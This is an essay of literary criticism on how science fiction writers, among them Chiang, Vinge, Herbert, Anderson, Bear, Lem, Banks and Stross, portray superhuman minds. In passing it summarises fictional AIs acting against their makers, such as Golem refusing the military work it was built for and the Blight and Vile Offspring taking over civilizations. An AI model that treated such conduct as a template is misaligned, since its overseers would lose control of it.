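Authors can also get help from experts or software. A novelist who knows nothing about surgery can ask a surgeon, and a character can combine the knowledge of twenty specialists whom the author consulted one at a time. A novelist who barely knows the rules of chess can run a modern chess program, which plays better than any person, and give its moves to a character. That character then plays superhuman chess on the page, and a grandmaster could check it. This is an exception to Vinge's Law as Yudkowsky worded it, but a narrow one, because the chess program can't help the author write the same character negotiating a treaty. The character is still limited to what the author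 can find out, by any means, before the book is published.

With these advantages, an author can convincingly fake many feats. Quick calculation and perfect memory take almost no effort, and wide learning takes some research. Foresight and insight into other people are also easy, since the author knows the ending and invented the people. A detective can deduce a stranger's whole history from a muddy boot because the author chose the history first and then added the mud.

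All these feats succeed or fail in the story, where the author decides what happens. An author cannot fake a feat that readers can test outside the story. Suppose a character discovers a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The author can write that the patients recover, but if the novel prints the formula, chemists can make the drug and try it. The formula will almost certainly fail, and if it works, the author has discovered a cure. The same goes for a new mathematical proof or a new theory of physics.

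The same problem arises with more ordinary things. A novelist can write that a speech moved a crowd to tears, but if the novel includes the speech, it has to move the reader too. This is also true of great poems and very funny jokes, because readers can judge them just by reading them.

Hindsight gives authors a partial way around this. An author today can have a Roman doctor work out that germs cause disease, an idea that is true and new in the doctor's world. Writers of historical fiction can therefore show the reader how a mind far ahead of its time reasons its way to a correct answer. Writers about the future can't do the same, because they would need discoveries that nobody has made yet.

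Yudkowsky thinks his three devices can sometimes let authors get more intelligence out of a character than they put in as labor, but he adds, "You cannot get something for nothing." He blames the stereotyped genius of Hollywood films on lazy writers who try to depict genius without doing any thinking. This seems right but incomplete. Planting, hindsight, help and long labor all produce thoughts that some person or existing machine could have had. They can make a character quicker, better informed and luckier than any human being, but they can't make its thoughts better in kind, which is what Vinge meant by strong superhumanity.

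### Ted Chiang's "Understand"

"Understand", a story by the American writer Ted Chiang published in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in August 1991, is a good test because its superhuman character narrates it himself, in the present tense, while his intelligence keeps rising. Describing him from a distance would have been easiest. The story is very nearly the one that John W. Campbell had told Vinge nobody could write.

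The narrator, Leon Greco, is a hologram designer. He falls through ice and almost drowns, and doctors treat his brain damage with an experimental drug, hormone K, which regrows his neurons and unexpectedly makes him more intelligent. He wants more of it. When the CIA takes an interest in him, he escapes, steals another dose and devotes himself to finding ever larger patterns in everything he knows. He then discovers that another patient, Reynolds, has become just as intelligent. Greco wants only to understand, but Reynolds wants to use his intelligence to improve the world and sees Greco as a threat. They meet and fight with their minds, and Reynolds kills Greco by speaking a single word.

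Chiang gives Greco ordinary intelligence at the start. The critical essay *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* finds the opening pages competent and rather familiar, and observes that the language becomes more elevated with each dose. It compares the story with Thomas Disch's novel *Camp Concentration* (1968), whose narrator is already a published poet with an IQ of 160 when his enhancement begins. Starting lower gives Chiang more room to show improvement. Readers are much better at noticing that a voice has become sharper than at judging how sharp it is, so a climb from ordinary to very clever can feel like a climb from very clever to superhuman.

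Chiang shows some of Greco's intelligence directly. In one scene Greco works out how light will reflect from a pair of gears in a hologram while he chats with an old friend, and Chiang runs the two activities together so that readers experience the divided attention. In a better example, Greco plants a program in a government computer that will replace his photograph whenever anyone asks for it, and then tells his pursuers what he has done. He expects this apparently pointless confession to make them think he is arrogant, so that they waste effort trying to exploit an arrogance he is only pretending to have. A reader can follow this reasoning, agree that it is clever and admit to not having thought of it. It is a small-scale version of Deep Blue's kind of surprise, in which a move that looks like a mistake turns out to be an advantage.

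Reynolds introduces himself by making the prices of five of Greco's stocks drop at the same moment. The initials of the five companies can be rearranged to spell "Greco". The reader can check the anagram, and anyone could have invented it. But the reader has to trust that Reynolds had a way to push down five share prices at once.

These are good tricks, but a clever person could devise any of them in a few evenings. Chiang only reports Greco's larger achievements, however. Greco finds existing languages too weak for his thoughts and starts designing a new one, including a dialect "coexpressive with all of mathematics", so that every equation will have an equivalent sentence. The passage, which appears in Crockett's interview with Chiang, *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025), describes what the language is for. It also explains that Greco will begin by re-examining basic logic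 to find the right components, but it includes no words of the language.

In the interview, Chiang told Crockett that he knows a perfect language is impossible, though the idea still fascinates him. He said that the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, so no language can correspond directly to reality. Mathematics, he added, is precise because its scope is narrow, and it stops being mathematics once people modify it to do everything that language does. Greco's language would only have to be much better than English, not perfect, so Chiang's view does not quite rule it out. But it does suggest that an author can write effectively about an invention with little belief in it. Chiang could describe the frustration that makes Greco want such a language because, as he said, most people have wished for a word that did not exist.

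Greco's other works follow the same pattern. He writes a long poem that he likens to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Ezra Pound's *Cantos*. The story never quotes a line of it, but Greco explains that he makes its new words by passing the words of one language through the grammatical endings of another. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* objects that Joyce had already done this. The objection is sharp because it identifies where added detail starts to work against the author. Readers can imagine something marvelous from the comparison alone, but once Greco describes the technique, they can see that a human being invented it.

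Greco also reports that physics has "a lovely unification", but he doesn't describe it. When he meets Reynolds, each states a revolutionary insight into sociology, Reynolds in five words and Greco in seven, but the story doesn't quote either one.

Chiang could have printed something unintelligible instead, such as a page of Greco's private notation. The same essay considers this and rejects it because a clever narrator would not address ordinary people that way. The page also would not have proved that Greco was superhuman, because readers could not have distinguished it from nonsense. Similarly, an amateur who sees a single strange chess move cannot tell whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue made it. The amateur can find out by continuing the game, but readers have no comparable way to test a page of notation.

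Chiang handles the duel better by having Greco face Vingean uncertainty. Each man has considered and dismissed a thousand crude attacks, such as poison on a doorknob or a strike from a military satellite, because each knows that the other will have foreseen them. Greco concludes that the decisive preparations will be those "that we could not predict". This is sound reasoning about an equal or superior opponent, and it means Chiang does not have to describe a superhuman strategy in advance.

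Greco attacks first, with a technique meant to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain. Reynolds has never studied this kind of weapon, but he works out what is happening and stops it within a second. He then attacks with the word "Understand", which leads Greco to put together clues that Reynolds planted in Greco's experience beforehand. They form a thought that destroys Greco's mind, though Chiang never describes the thought. Chiang does something similar to the reader, who saw the word in the title and took it for a harmless theme. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of planting, and Chiang does it about as well as it can be done.

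In a 2022 MetaFilter discussion, *The sublime science fiction of Ted Chiang*, one reader remarked that authors often attempt superhumanly smart characters without being up to the task, but that Chiang is. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* is nearly as admiring, but it attributes most of Greco's apparent intelligence to the reader's habit of trusting a narrator. It points out that Greco never says anything that Chiang could not have said.

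The essay also considers the possibility that Greco is a mental patient whose "hormone K" is an ordinary pill, and calls this reading fun but implausible. It is implausible mainly because of the story's genre. Very little in Greco's own words rules it out, since a deluded man with a gift for tactics could also claim a unified physics and an unquotable poem. So Greco is convincing as a very quick, observant and ruthless strategist, qualities that an author's advantages can supply. His superhuman ideas are convincing only in that a good reader is willing to grant them. The story is a considerable success, but it fails as a counterexample to Vinge's Law because Chiang left out the thoughts that would break the law.

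Greco complains that existing languages are hardly fit for speech, let alone thought, yet he narrates in lucid English until the moment he dies. The simplest explanation is that Chiang, however skilled, had to write in a language that he and his readers knew. The essay suggests instead that Greco may survive as Reynolds's servant, reduced to about Chiang's level of intelligence, or that readers are somehow overhearing his thoughts, but the story offers little support for either idea.

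## How did Vinge and others keep superhuman minds out of view?

A superhuman mind narrates Ted Chiang's "Understand", but most writers have kept such minds further away. In his 2003 notes on the singularity essay, Vinge suggested classifying space adventures by how their authors deal with superhuman machines. He wrote that his profession has a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He told Blaschke the same year that readers can often spot the trick. In these stories, superhuman minds have not arrived yet, or something keeps them offstage or limits them, so that the story can still be about "human-size characters".

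Writing about a world with no superhuman minds is simpler than keeping them at a distance, but a world without a singularity is no evidence for or against any of the five claims about what lies beyond one. An author who keeps the minds at a distance has to decide how much of them the other characters can see. Vinge usually took this approach. In his 2005 talk, he estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure, including almost all of his own, had posthuman or transhuman players in the background.

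### Skipping the event

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) depends on the "bobble", a mirrored sphere inside which time stops. A person in a bobble set for a thousand years comes out no older. The novelist Jo Walton (2009) explains in *Murder in deep time* that people are using bobbles for all kinds of things when everyone outside them suddenly disappears, some time in the twenty-third century. Those inside come out to an almost empty Earth. Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple with very advanced equipment, spend fifty million years gathering these survivors, mostly by jumping forward in bobbles themselves. Then someone tampers with their computers so that one jump leaves Marta outside. She dies alone, long before the others emerge, and Wil Brierson, a policeman from an earlier century, has to find out who did it. He also asks the suspects what happened to the human race.

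*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the scholarly book *Singularities* (2013), lists alien invasion, ecological crisis and nuclear war among the explanations for humanity's disappearance that Vinge raises and dismisses in *Marooned in Realtime*, and concludes that only a singularity remains. The blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) agrees that Vinge seems to favor this answer but notes that he never quite commits to it. The plot fits the essay's more cautious reading better, because one survivor, Della Lu, has explored the galaxy for thousands of years and found two other civilizations that vanished in a similar way, but no proof of what happened to them.

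The character who argues for a singularity extrapolates a trend to forecast what posthumans could do, but he doesn't forecast what they would want. He says that people could raise human intelligence by 2200, and guesses that by the middle of the century they could achieve any goal they could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years after that, he says, there would still be goals and striving, "but not what we could understand".

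Vinge gives him some evidence, because the bobbles have preserved people from different dates. Survivors who left even slightly later have far better technology. A reader commenting on Walton's article remembered two couples, but warned that the details might be wrong. One couple spent their life savings on the best equipment available. The other left a few months later with vastly superior supplies from a neighborhood store. The 2012 blog essay recalls a group of slightly enhanced people who learned to distill antimatter from the Sun, and a slightly smarter group from two years later who found this boring. The survivors show how technology was advancing until just before the disappearance, and the reader, like the characters, has to extrapolate from there.

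Vinge concedes that nobody can work out what a superhuman mind would think, and his character adds that nobody at the human level could understand it. He doesn't describe the posthuman world even from the outside, because none of it is left. He does show how fast things were changing at the end and what it is like to live with the gap. A murder mystery suits this method because its readers expect to infer an unseen event from its traces. They also expect a solution, but Vinge gives a certain one only for Marta's death.

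### Changing the physics

Skipping the singularity keeps superhuman minds out of view only if everyone who went through it is gone. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge wanted superhuman minds and human heroes to coexist. His solution, which he called a "magical assumption" in the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, was to make superhuman intelligence impossible in some parts of the galaxy.

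The novel's galaxy has four Zones, arranged roughly as shells around its center:

- In the Unthinking Depths, at the center, even human-level intelligence is impossible. A crew that strayed in would become too stupid to fly out.
- In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, people can think normally, but nobody can build a truly intelligent machine or travel faster than light.
- In the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and machines can be about as intelligent as people. Most of the story takes place here.
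- In the Transcend, at the outer edge, minds can become superhuman. The characters call such minds Powers. A civilization that reaches its singularity moves out here and takes up activities that mystify everyone it leaves behind.

A Power cannot simply take over the rest of the galaxy. Vinge told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction journal, that superhuman creatures would die, suspend operations or become dumber if they entered the Slow Zone.

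The Zones also let Vinge place different levels of technology in different regions of space. He told Lightspeed that he could otherwise have included all these levels only by having them follow one another as history progressed. His characters can therefore live near a singularity, rather than before or after it as in an ordinary future, and ships, messages and refugees cross the border. John Clute, a science fiction critic, traced the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*, in which the whole solar system leaves a region of space that has been slowing thought. Clute (2020), in *Introduction*, wrote that Vinge turned the idea into "a describable universe within which stories can be told". Vinge made no scientific claims for the Zones, which he called "just a fiction to make these stories possible" in an interview with McCauley (2009), *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*.

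The Zones explain why the Powers have left ordinary people alive, but Vinge still has to show the Powers. He admits the difficulty in the prologue, where human researchers wake a malign Power, the Blight, in an ancient archive. SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a study guide, quotes the line: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." After that, readers know the Blight mostly by its effects, as it takes over civilizations and turns their people into puppets.

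A better example is Old One, a Power that becomes curious about the Blight and contacts Relay, a company that carries messages between civilizations. According to SuperSummary, Old One uses so much of Relay's capacity that it nearly destroys the organization, and the managers have to restrict it to a single transceiver. The damage done by its curiosity shows readers how large Old One is compared with the people dealing with it, but they learn nothing about its reasoning.

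Old One also reconstructs a man, Pham Nuwen, from remains in a wrecked spaceship and uses him as its agent and go-between. Pham talks like a human, falls in love with Ravna, a human employee of Relay, and does not know whether his memories are real. When the Blight kills Old One, the dying Power forces some of its knowledge into his head. Afterwards he sometimes stares at a display for hours while this material uses his brain. Those hours may produce an instant of thinking at the level of a Power, but Pham doesn't consciously remember it. Vinge can therefore place superhuman thought inside a character readers understand without having to describe the thought.

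Vinge's working notes show that he added this version of Pham to solve a problem. In the earliest draft, Ravna was a secret agent, and an alien humanoid was to help her. Vinge recalled in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that he wrote as far as the fall of Relay before deciding that the story was "unacceptably weak". Changing Pham gave him "a direct witness" on the nature of the Powers and a romance that he felt able to describe. The other half of the plot, about doglike aliens with medieval technology, had gone smoothly from the start. Vinge also mentioned ordinary difficulties in Ravna's half, such as how to account for the many months of a space voyage, so the Powers did not cause all the trouble there.

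At the end, Pham sets off a device that pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years. This destroys the Blight but also ruins thousands of civilizations and kills trillions. The reader can follow what the device does and why Pham uses it, but not how it works. Vinge concedes that humans can't depict superhuman thoughts, but he goes a long way toward refuting the claim that nobody can describe such a world from outside. The Powers are more than a label because they decide what happens to everyone else. But the description depends on the borders between zones. Vinge shows what it would be like to live near superhuman minds that cannot easily reach you, and people on Earth would probably not meet them that way.

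The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place inside the Slow Zone, and its characters do not know that any other Zone exists. Humans have traveled between the stars for thousands of years without inventing true AI or faster-than-light travel, which they call the "Failed Dreams". Their software is so old and deeply layered that they employ "programmer-archaeologists" to dig through it. Vinge told Prometheus that a civilization in such a world may also keep making itself more efficient until it eventually has no slack left, so that a small failure can bring it down even if most of its people understand the risk.

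Walton (2011), in *A Finite Future*, called the singularity "completely kooky" but gave Vinge's belief in it much of the credit for this setting. She argued that having to avoid a singularity helped him as the constraints of verse helped Keats and Frost. This seems right about *A Deepness in the Sky*, because a writer who expected endless progress, or who had never thought about it, would have had little reason to ask what people do when progress has permanently stopped.

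### Stopping short

An author can also end the story before any superhuman mind clearly appears. Vinge set *Rainbows End* (2006) in San Diego in 2025. Doctors have cured an elderly poet, Robert Gu, of Alzheimer's disease, and he has to learn to live in a city where people wear their computers and see network images laid over everything. The plot concerns a new technique for mass mind control.

One of the plotters calls himself Rabbit. The SF Encyclopedia notes that he appears only as an avatar, an image projected over the network, and that he may be an AI, though Vinge never makes his identity clear. A human author can write a character as clever, vain and funny as Rabbit, but the uncertainty about what he is is more interesting. If he is an AI, the singularity may already have started, and the intelligence officers who hired him can't tell. Such uncertainty is one of the few things about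 the first days of a singularity that anyone can plausibly depict, because the people living through them might not know it had started.

Vinge stops here, which lets him avoid the five claims without answering them. He needs only ordinary extrapolation over about twenty years, which he never said was impossible. But reality soon catches up with a novel set so near in the future. He told McCauley in 2009 that he was pretty happy with the novel's record so far, but that its ideas were passing from "this is crazy" to "this is blasé" painfully fast. The year in which he set it has now passed. If Vinge was right about when the singularity will happen, authors who use this approach will have fewer and fewer years in which to set their stories.

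### Forbidding the machines

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than twenty thousand years from now, in an empire with starships but no computers. Long before the story begins, people rose against thinking machines in a war called the Butlerian Jihad. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the name alludes to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagined machines gaining power over people. The survivors made the ban on such machines a religious commandment. Human beings now do the machines' work. Mentats are specially trained to perform calculations, and navigators take a drug that gives them glimpses of the future so they can steer ships safely between the stars.

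Vinge gave a reason in 1993 to doubt that such a ban could last. He argued that every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Many noble families in Herbert's empire would like to destroy one another, and any of them could gain by breaking the ban. Religious horror might hold them back for a few generations, but it seems unlikely to do so for ten thousand years. Perhaps Herbert saw this himself, since in later volumes engineers on the planet Ix quietly find ways around the ban.

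The ban also covers only machines, which leaves open Vinge's biological route to superhuman intelligence. A religious sisterhood has spent many generations breeding people to produce a man with extraordinary mental powers. The result is the hero, Paul Atreides, who can see possible futures. Herbert has to write about a mind that exceeds his own in at least one respect. He does this largely by describing how Paul's visions frighten and trap him.

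*Dune* is weak evidence about what authors can depict. Herbert wrote it almost two decades before Vinge's column in *Omni*, and he may have banned computers mainly because he wanted to write about human abilities and feudal politics. He does show very well how a society might organize itself around the absence of a technology. Vinge's other obvious work-around, a huge disaster, has a similar use. Vinge told Blaschke that a disaster leaves behind mixtures of old and new technology that an author can describe.

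### The people left behind

Other authors include superhuman minds but tell much of the story through a character without one. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), Earth leaves a field that has slowed nerve cells for millions of years, and every person and animal becomes several times more intelligent. Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability, rises to about the reader's level or a little above it. People who used to be normal rise far beyond him and lose interest in farming. Brock ends up running the farm with the help of his dog and some escaped circus animals.

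Anderson uses Brock to solve his problem as Vinge used Norman the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!". But Anderson also includes the superhuman people whom Vinge left for a sequel, and he shows them through Brock, who is less intelligent than they are. Brock notices that they talk less, forget to eat, and abandon jobs on which other people depend. Eventually most of them leave for the stars, and the Earth is left to Brock and others like him.

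Anderson also follows some of the superhuman people directly, particularly the physicist Peter Corinth. Anderson explains that they now communicate in a few syllables and gestures, and gives the reader a full translation. In translation, they worry about their marriages and the government much as they did before. Brock understands less, but his chapters are more convincing because Anderson doesn't have to supply the thoughts that Brock misses.

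In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (a story in 1983 and a novel in 1985), the biotechnologist Vergil Ulam makes his own white blood cells intelligent. When his employers order him to destroy them, he injects them into himself and smuggles them out. The cells learn about his body, improve it and then spread to other people. They soon absorb nearly everyone in North America. Vinge used *Blood Music* as his example of a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes only a few hundred hours.

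Bear uses two witnesses in the novel. Suzy McKenzie, a young woman who describes herself as slow, is one of the few people whom the cells leave unchanged. She wanders through a New York that they have covered and rebuilt, and because she wouldn't expect to understand it, Bear can describe what she sees without explaining it. Michael Bernard, an infected scientist who has sealed himself in a laboratory in Germany, talks with the cells inside him and can ask them questions that Suzy can't. But the cells gradually change him, and Bear has to follow him into their world, which contains a good deal of human memory. Once a witness is close enough to understand the cells, he is no longer an outsider, and the author has to depict the thoughts that the witness was meant to help him avoid.

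Chiang's witnesses are experts who cannot fully understand the superhuman work they describe. "The Evolution of Human Science", a story a few pages long that first appeared in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal of the future. "Metahumans", people whose enhanced minds can pass knowledge directly to one another, now do all the original research, and no human has submitted any to the journal for twenty-five years. The metahumans sometimes publish accounts in human language, but these are simplified translations of work that nobody without their abilities can fully grasp.

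Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some study the translated papers as scholars study scripture. Others take metahuman devices apart, hoping to learn the principles behind them rather than to copy them. The editorial calmly considers whether this work is still worth doing. It concludes that people need not feel intimidated, because humans no smarter than the editorial's readers developed the technology that made metahumans possible.

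Chiang's scientists cannot work out what metahumans think, and they only partly understand even the published results. He does not invent any metahuman discoveries, so he avoids the trouble that Greco's poem and language caused him in "Understand". Yet he says a great deal about the world after a singularity, including who would still have a job, what parents might choose for their children, and how an educated person might keep some dignity. The piece is also relevant to the claim that readers would not care about such a world, because the editor's careful cheerfulness is rather moving even though the metahumans hardly matter to a reader.

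### Minds that talk down to us

An author who lets a superhuman mind talk has to write what it says. Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, tried this in *Golem XIV*, which he began in 1973 and published in full in 1981. The book is presented as a set of documents about a supercomputer that the American military builds to plan its wars. Golem finds philosophy more interesting than strategy and refuses to cooperate. The army gives up on the machine as a bad investment, and Golem moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to invited scholars.

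Lem prints two of the lectures at length. In the one on humankind, Golem argues that people mistake living things for the purpose of evolution, when organisms are only messengers that exist to carry the genetic code from one generation to the next. Lem published this three years before the biologist Richard Dawkins popularized a similar view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Lem gives the argument rather than reporting that it was brilliant, so readers can judge it. It is impressive, but it didn't require a superhuman mind, since Lem was able to think of it.

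Golem's other lecture is about itself, and Lem uses it to explain what a depiction of such a mind has to leave out. Golem has no personality in the human sense and adopts one to address its audience. It describes intelligence as a series of levels with barriers between them. A mind cannot cross a barrier by learning and has to rebuild itself, without knowing beforehand what it will become or whether it will survive. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, has stopped talking to people. Golem eventually falls silent too, and the scholars disagree about whether it has reached a higher level or broken down.

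Lem accepts that some truths would be beyond human readers, but he thinks a superhuman mind would still have something to tell them. His method is harder than using a witness who sees only the effects of such a mind, because he has to write good lectures for Golem. When Golem's reasoning seems merely human, a reader can suppose that Golem has simplified it for the audience, as a physicist does when talking to children. That excuse is reasonable, but it means that no weak passage could count against Golem's intelligence.

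The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks made his superhuman machines much more sociable. From *Consider Phlebas* (1987) onward, he wrote about the Culture, a rich interstellar society in which artificial Minds run the starships and the huge artificial worlds where most people live. The Minds choose their own names, such as *Of Course I Still Love You*, and they chat, tease and scheme. A Mind can hold thousands of conversations at once while flying a ship. Humans live comfortably under their care, and the Minds make most of the important decisions.

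Much of what Banks shows directly is weak superhumanity. The Minds are extremely fast, know almost everything and can attend to many things at once, but their jokes and loyalties could be a person's. This is easy to accept when a Mind is speaking to a human passenger, because it would naturally use a manner that the passenger enjoys. But in *Excession* (1996), the Minds have long exchanges among themselves, with no passenger to please, and still sound like witty diplomats who distrust one another. These passages can be read as translations, like Anderson's, but a simpler explanation is that Banks wanted characters and gave them minds he was able to write.

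Banks keeps the stranger part of the Minds' lives out of view. They spend their spare time exploring imaginary universes with different physical laws, and Banks says they enjoy this so much that the real universe can hardly compete, but he does not try to reproduce the experience. Whole civilizations can also "Sublime", leaving ordinary space for a form of existence about which those left behind learn little. Clute observes that civilizations in Vinge's upper Beyond disappear from the story in the same way. Both authors can therefore write only about beings that have not yet left, though Clute notes that Banks took a more negative view of such disappearances than Vinge did.

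### Are these evasions?

A skeptical reader could complain that all these authors avoided the task. Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write the story of a superhuman mind, and they wrote instead about a policeman, a farmhand and a journal editor. Anyone can write that a machine did something beyond human comprehension, and they could write the same about a stupid machine.

The best reply is that a human narrator would probably not know what superhuman minds were thinking. A medieval villager might record that soldiers arrived in the spring, burned the mill and left, without knowing about the treaty or the royal marriage behind the raid. The record would be accurate, but the villager would have to invent any explanation of the king's reasoning. If superhuman minds existed, most people would probably know them in the same way, through shortages, gifts, spokesmen and long silences. A human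 narrator who reported their thoughts would be less believable than one who reported that Relay's computers had suddenly stopped working for anyone else.

This defense works well for Brock's chapters, the scenes at Relay and Chiang's editorial, where superhuman minds are present but the narrator cannot see into them. It does not defend Herbert's ban or the Zones themselves, which change the world so that the narrator has less to explain. An outside view is also accurate only if it contains something to see. Readers learn about Old One's size, needs and indifference from its effect on Relay, but they learn nothing from a god who appears in one sentence and does something indescribable.

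The reply also assumes that humans will still exist and be free enough to have adventures. Anderson, Bear and Vinge all make their superhuman minds go away, which leaves the remaining humans free to act. In his essay, Vinge suggests a darker reason why minds of about human ability might survive: a posthuman world would still have jobs for them, perhaps as parts of larger minds. In his 2005 talk he illustrated this with his story "The Cookie Monster" (2003), in which customer-support workers discover that they are uploads, people whose minds run as software, and that their employer keeps restarting them with no memory of earlier runs. The employer is only an ambitious human, but the story gives a good reason for a narrow point of view, because someone has built the workers' world so that they know very little.

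None of this helps an author whose main characters are becoming superhuman. Brock can stay on his farm and describe the others from there, but a story about people who keep enhancing their own minds has no fixed outside viewpoint.

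## How does Charles Stross depict a singularity in Accelerando?

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows one family, the Macxes, through the years before, during and after a singularity, as people keep enhancing their own minds. At first the Macxes are ahead of nearly everyone else. By the end they live between the stars, because minds they can't understand have taken the solar system apart.

### One family, nine stories

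*Accelerando* began as a single story, "Lobsters". Stross told *Locus* that it seemed to need a sequel, and that halfway through writing the sequel he got the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies about three generations. *Asimov's Science Fiction* published the nine stories between June 2001 and December 2004, and the book came out in July 2005.

Manfred Macx, the hero of the first three stories, travels around Europe giving away business ideas that make other people rich. In Amsterdam he takes a phone call from what claims to be a Russian AI that wants to defect. Glenn (2022) explains in *HADRON AGE SF (42)* that the callers are really uploaded brain scans of California spiny lobsters. Manfred finds them work with an entrepreneur who needs a crew for a space project. The middle stories are about his daughter Amber, who sends an uploaded copy of herself in a ship the size of a drink can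 to an alien communications router three light-years away. The last three stories center on Sirhan, the son of the Amber who stayed behind.

The gaps in time between the stories are uneven. The second story begins three years after the first, while the last takes place about 180 years after the family fled the solar system. Vinge skipped the whole singularity in *Marooned in Realtime*, whereas Stross crosses it in nine steps. He can therefore usually leave out the moment of invention and show a family living with the result. The reader also sees several stages of the change and can feel it accelerate.

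### Jargon and bulletins

Stross explains very little of his vocabulary. In "Lobsters", Manfred has a "junkbuster proxy" and tells the supposed Russian AI to post its "state vector" on "the p2p nets". A technically minded reader in 2001 would have known or guessed most of these terms. In the last story, Sirhan has an "eigenmother", his house has "T-gates", and the cat has "ackles". The blogger lethargic_man calls the technique "crammed prose" and traces it to Bruce Sterling's 1985 novel *Schismatrix*.

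Most of these terms are ordinary once someone explains them. Sirhan's son is two hundred megaseconds old, which Stross translates as seven years. A T-gate is a door to somewhere far away. The reader is like Vinge's Mark Twain, who did not know some facts about television but could have understood them. Stross told the news agency AFP in 2025 that he had been trying to "bottle up all the future shock" he was living with as a programmer. Jargon conveys this shock well because it reproduces the feeling of falling behind, which real people have, and Stross did not need to imagine a superhuman mind to write it.

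He also interrupts the stories with summaries of the state of the solar system. In "Lobsters" the summary is the news, which Manfred reads in his glasses. One item reports that researchers in San Diego are uploading lobsters one neuron at a time, which is a clue that uploaded lobsters have been telephoning him. Later summaries come from a narrator, and no character reads them. A LessWrong post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, collects many of them because they summarize the book fairly well without its human plot.

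A comment on the post quotes at length from the summary headed as the moment of maximum change, which is full of quantities. Ten billion humans are alive, each served by a billion software agents, and eight in ten have joined the transformation. Mercury is gone, and Venus is next. A planetary immune system that grew out of the World Health Organization is containing a million outbreaks of runaway self-copying machines. In the next summary, the two billion people who stayed out of the transformation are hiding behind walls and wondering why the culture they resented has gone quiet.

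Stross's description is from the outside, and it is much more specific than "something incomprehensible happened". But he can be this specific only because he chose to describe things that a telescope or a census could record.

### Too many Manfreds

Stross's characters can copy their minds, send the copies off to live different lives, and merge them again. Vinge had guessed that superhuman minds might do the same. Stross keeps his characters recognizable mainly by giving them family problems. When the uploaded Amber comes home, she has to deal with a grown son whom her other self had while she was away.

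The last story contains at least four versions of Manfred. One is a recording of the dead Manfred, kept in a shrine, which Sirhan consults every few months and which asks what year it is. Another is Manni, a seven-year-old clone whom Sirhan and his wife Rita are raising as their son. Manni also has an adult "ghost", a simulated older self who lives in a virtual New York. The recording decides to come back to life in a new body, and he receives the ghost's memories while walking to Sirhan's house. Manni says "Hello, me" when he reaches the door.

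The joke works because Stross treats the merger as a sudden attack of memory, which a reader can roughly imagine. He handles faster thinking in a similar way. When Sirhan needs to think hard during an argument, he splits off a crowd of partial selves to examine different sides of the question, and their conclusions return a moment later. Stross shows the interruption and one sensible conclusion but leaves out what the partial selves thought, whereas Greg Egan tends to write such minds from the inside.

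### What the family can't follow

The planets become a Matrioshka brain, a set of computer shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist, proposed the design in the late 1990s. The innermost shell runs on sunlight and gives off waste heat. The next shell runs on that heat, and so on outward until the star's energy is nearly used up. In the novel, the unfinished shells contain barely a thousandth of the planets' mass but already have enough computing power for a billion civilizations like the one that built them.

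Stross gives two reasons why outsiders can't know what happens inside. The first is bandwidth, since so much is going on that no observer could receive more than a sliver of it. The second is that the minds there have thoughts "as far beyond human imagination as a microprocessor is beyond a nematode worm". The bandwidth problem is only a shortage of information, like Vinge's later comparison with an event horizon. The second reason is a stronger claim, that people could not understand a true account even if they received one. It does not follow from the first, though Stross gives the two within a few lines of each other.

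The brain's inhabitants trade under a system called Economics 2.0. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) calls it the novel's most hilarious idea and quotes the explanation. Money adds one layer between the things people exchange, and options contracts add several more. Economics 2.0 replaces all of these with a framework built on the traders' desires and the value of their experiences. To agree on a price, a trader would presumably have to model everyone else's mind, which an unmodified human can't do. The explanation is partly a parody of financial jargon. It gives a reason why humans lose, which is all the plot needs, but it isn't detailed enough for anyone to trade with.

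The humans call the minds that flourish in this economy the Vile Offspring. Stross never makes any of them a full character. The human characters know them through the missing planets, muttering that humans can barely interpret, and the crowds of dead historical figures that the Offspring re-create and leave for the refugees to look after.

In the novel, these powerful minds don't expand and swallow the refugees too because they can't bear to be far from the center, where messages travel fastest. The nearest star is a little over four light-years from the Sun, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a wait of more than eight million years for a reply. It would be ruined long before then. Each of these civilizations eventually destroys itself through competition, leaving burned-out brains across the galaxy.

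One commenter on the LessWrong post didn't believe this, and argued that even traders who care only about the next instant could value a distant star through a chain of contracts in which each gets its value from the next. Another reader asked why nobody sends out a single self-copying probe. Both objections seem right to me as economics, and they point to an awkwardness in the design.

Stross needs the Offspring to stay at home for the same reason Vinge needed his Zones. To keep them there, he has to predict what superhuman minds would want.

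### The cat makes a request

Aineko, the family's cat, is the only superhuman mind with a large speaking part. It begins as Manfred's robot pet. In the online interview *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, Stross (2003) said he made the name by altering "Aibo", Sony's robot dog, into something like "AI cat". Manfred keeps moving the cat's neural network into better bodies, and Pamela, his fiancée and later his ex-wife, keeps hacking it. For years they treat it as a toy or a useful gadget.

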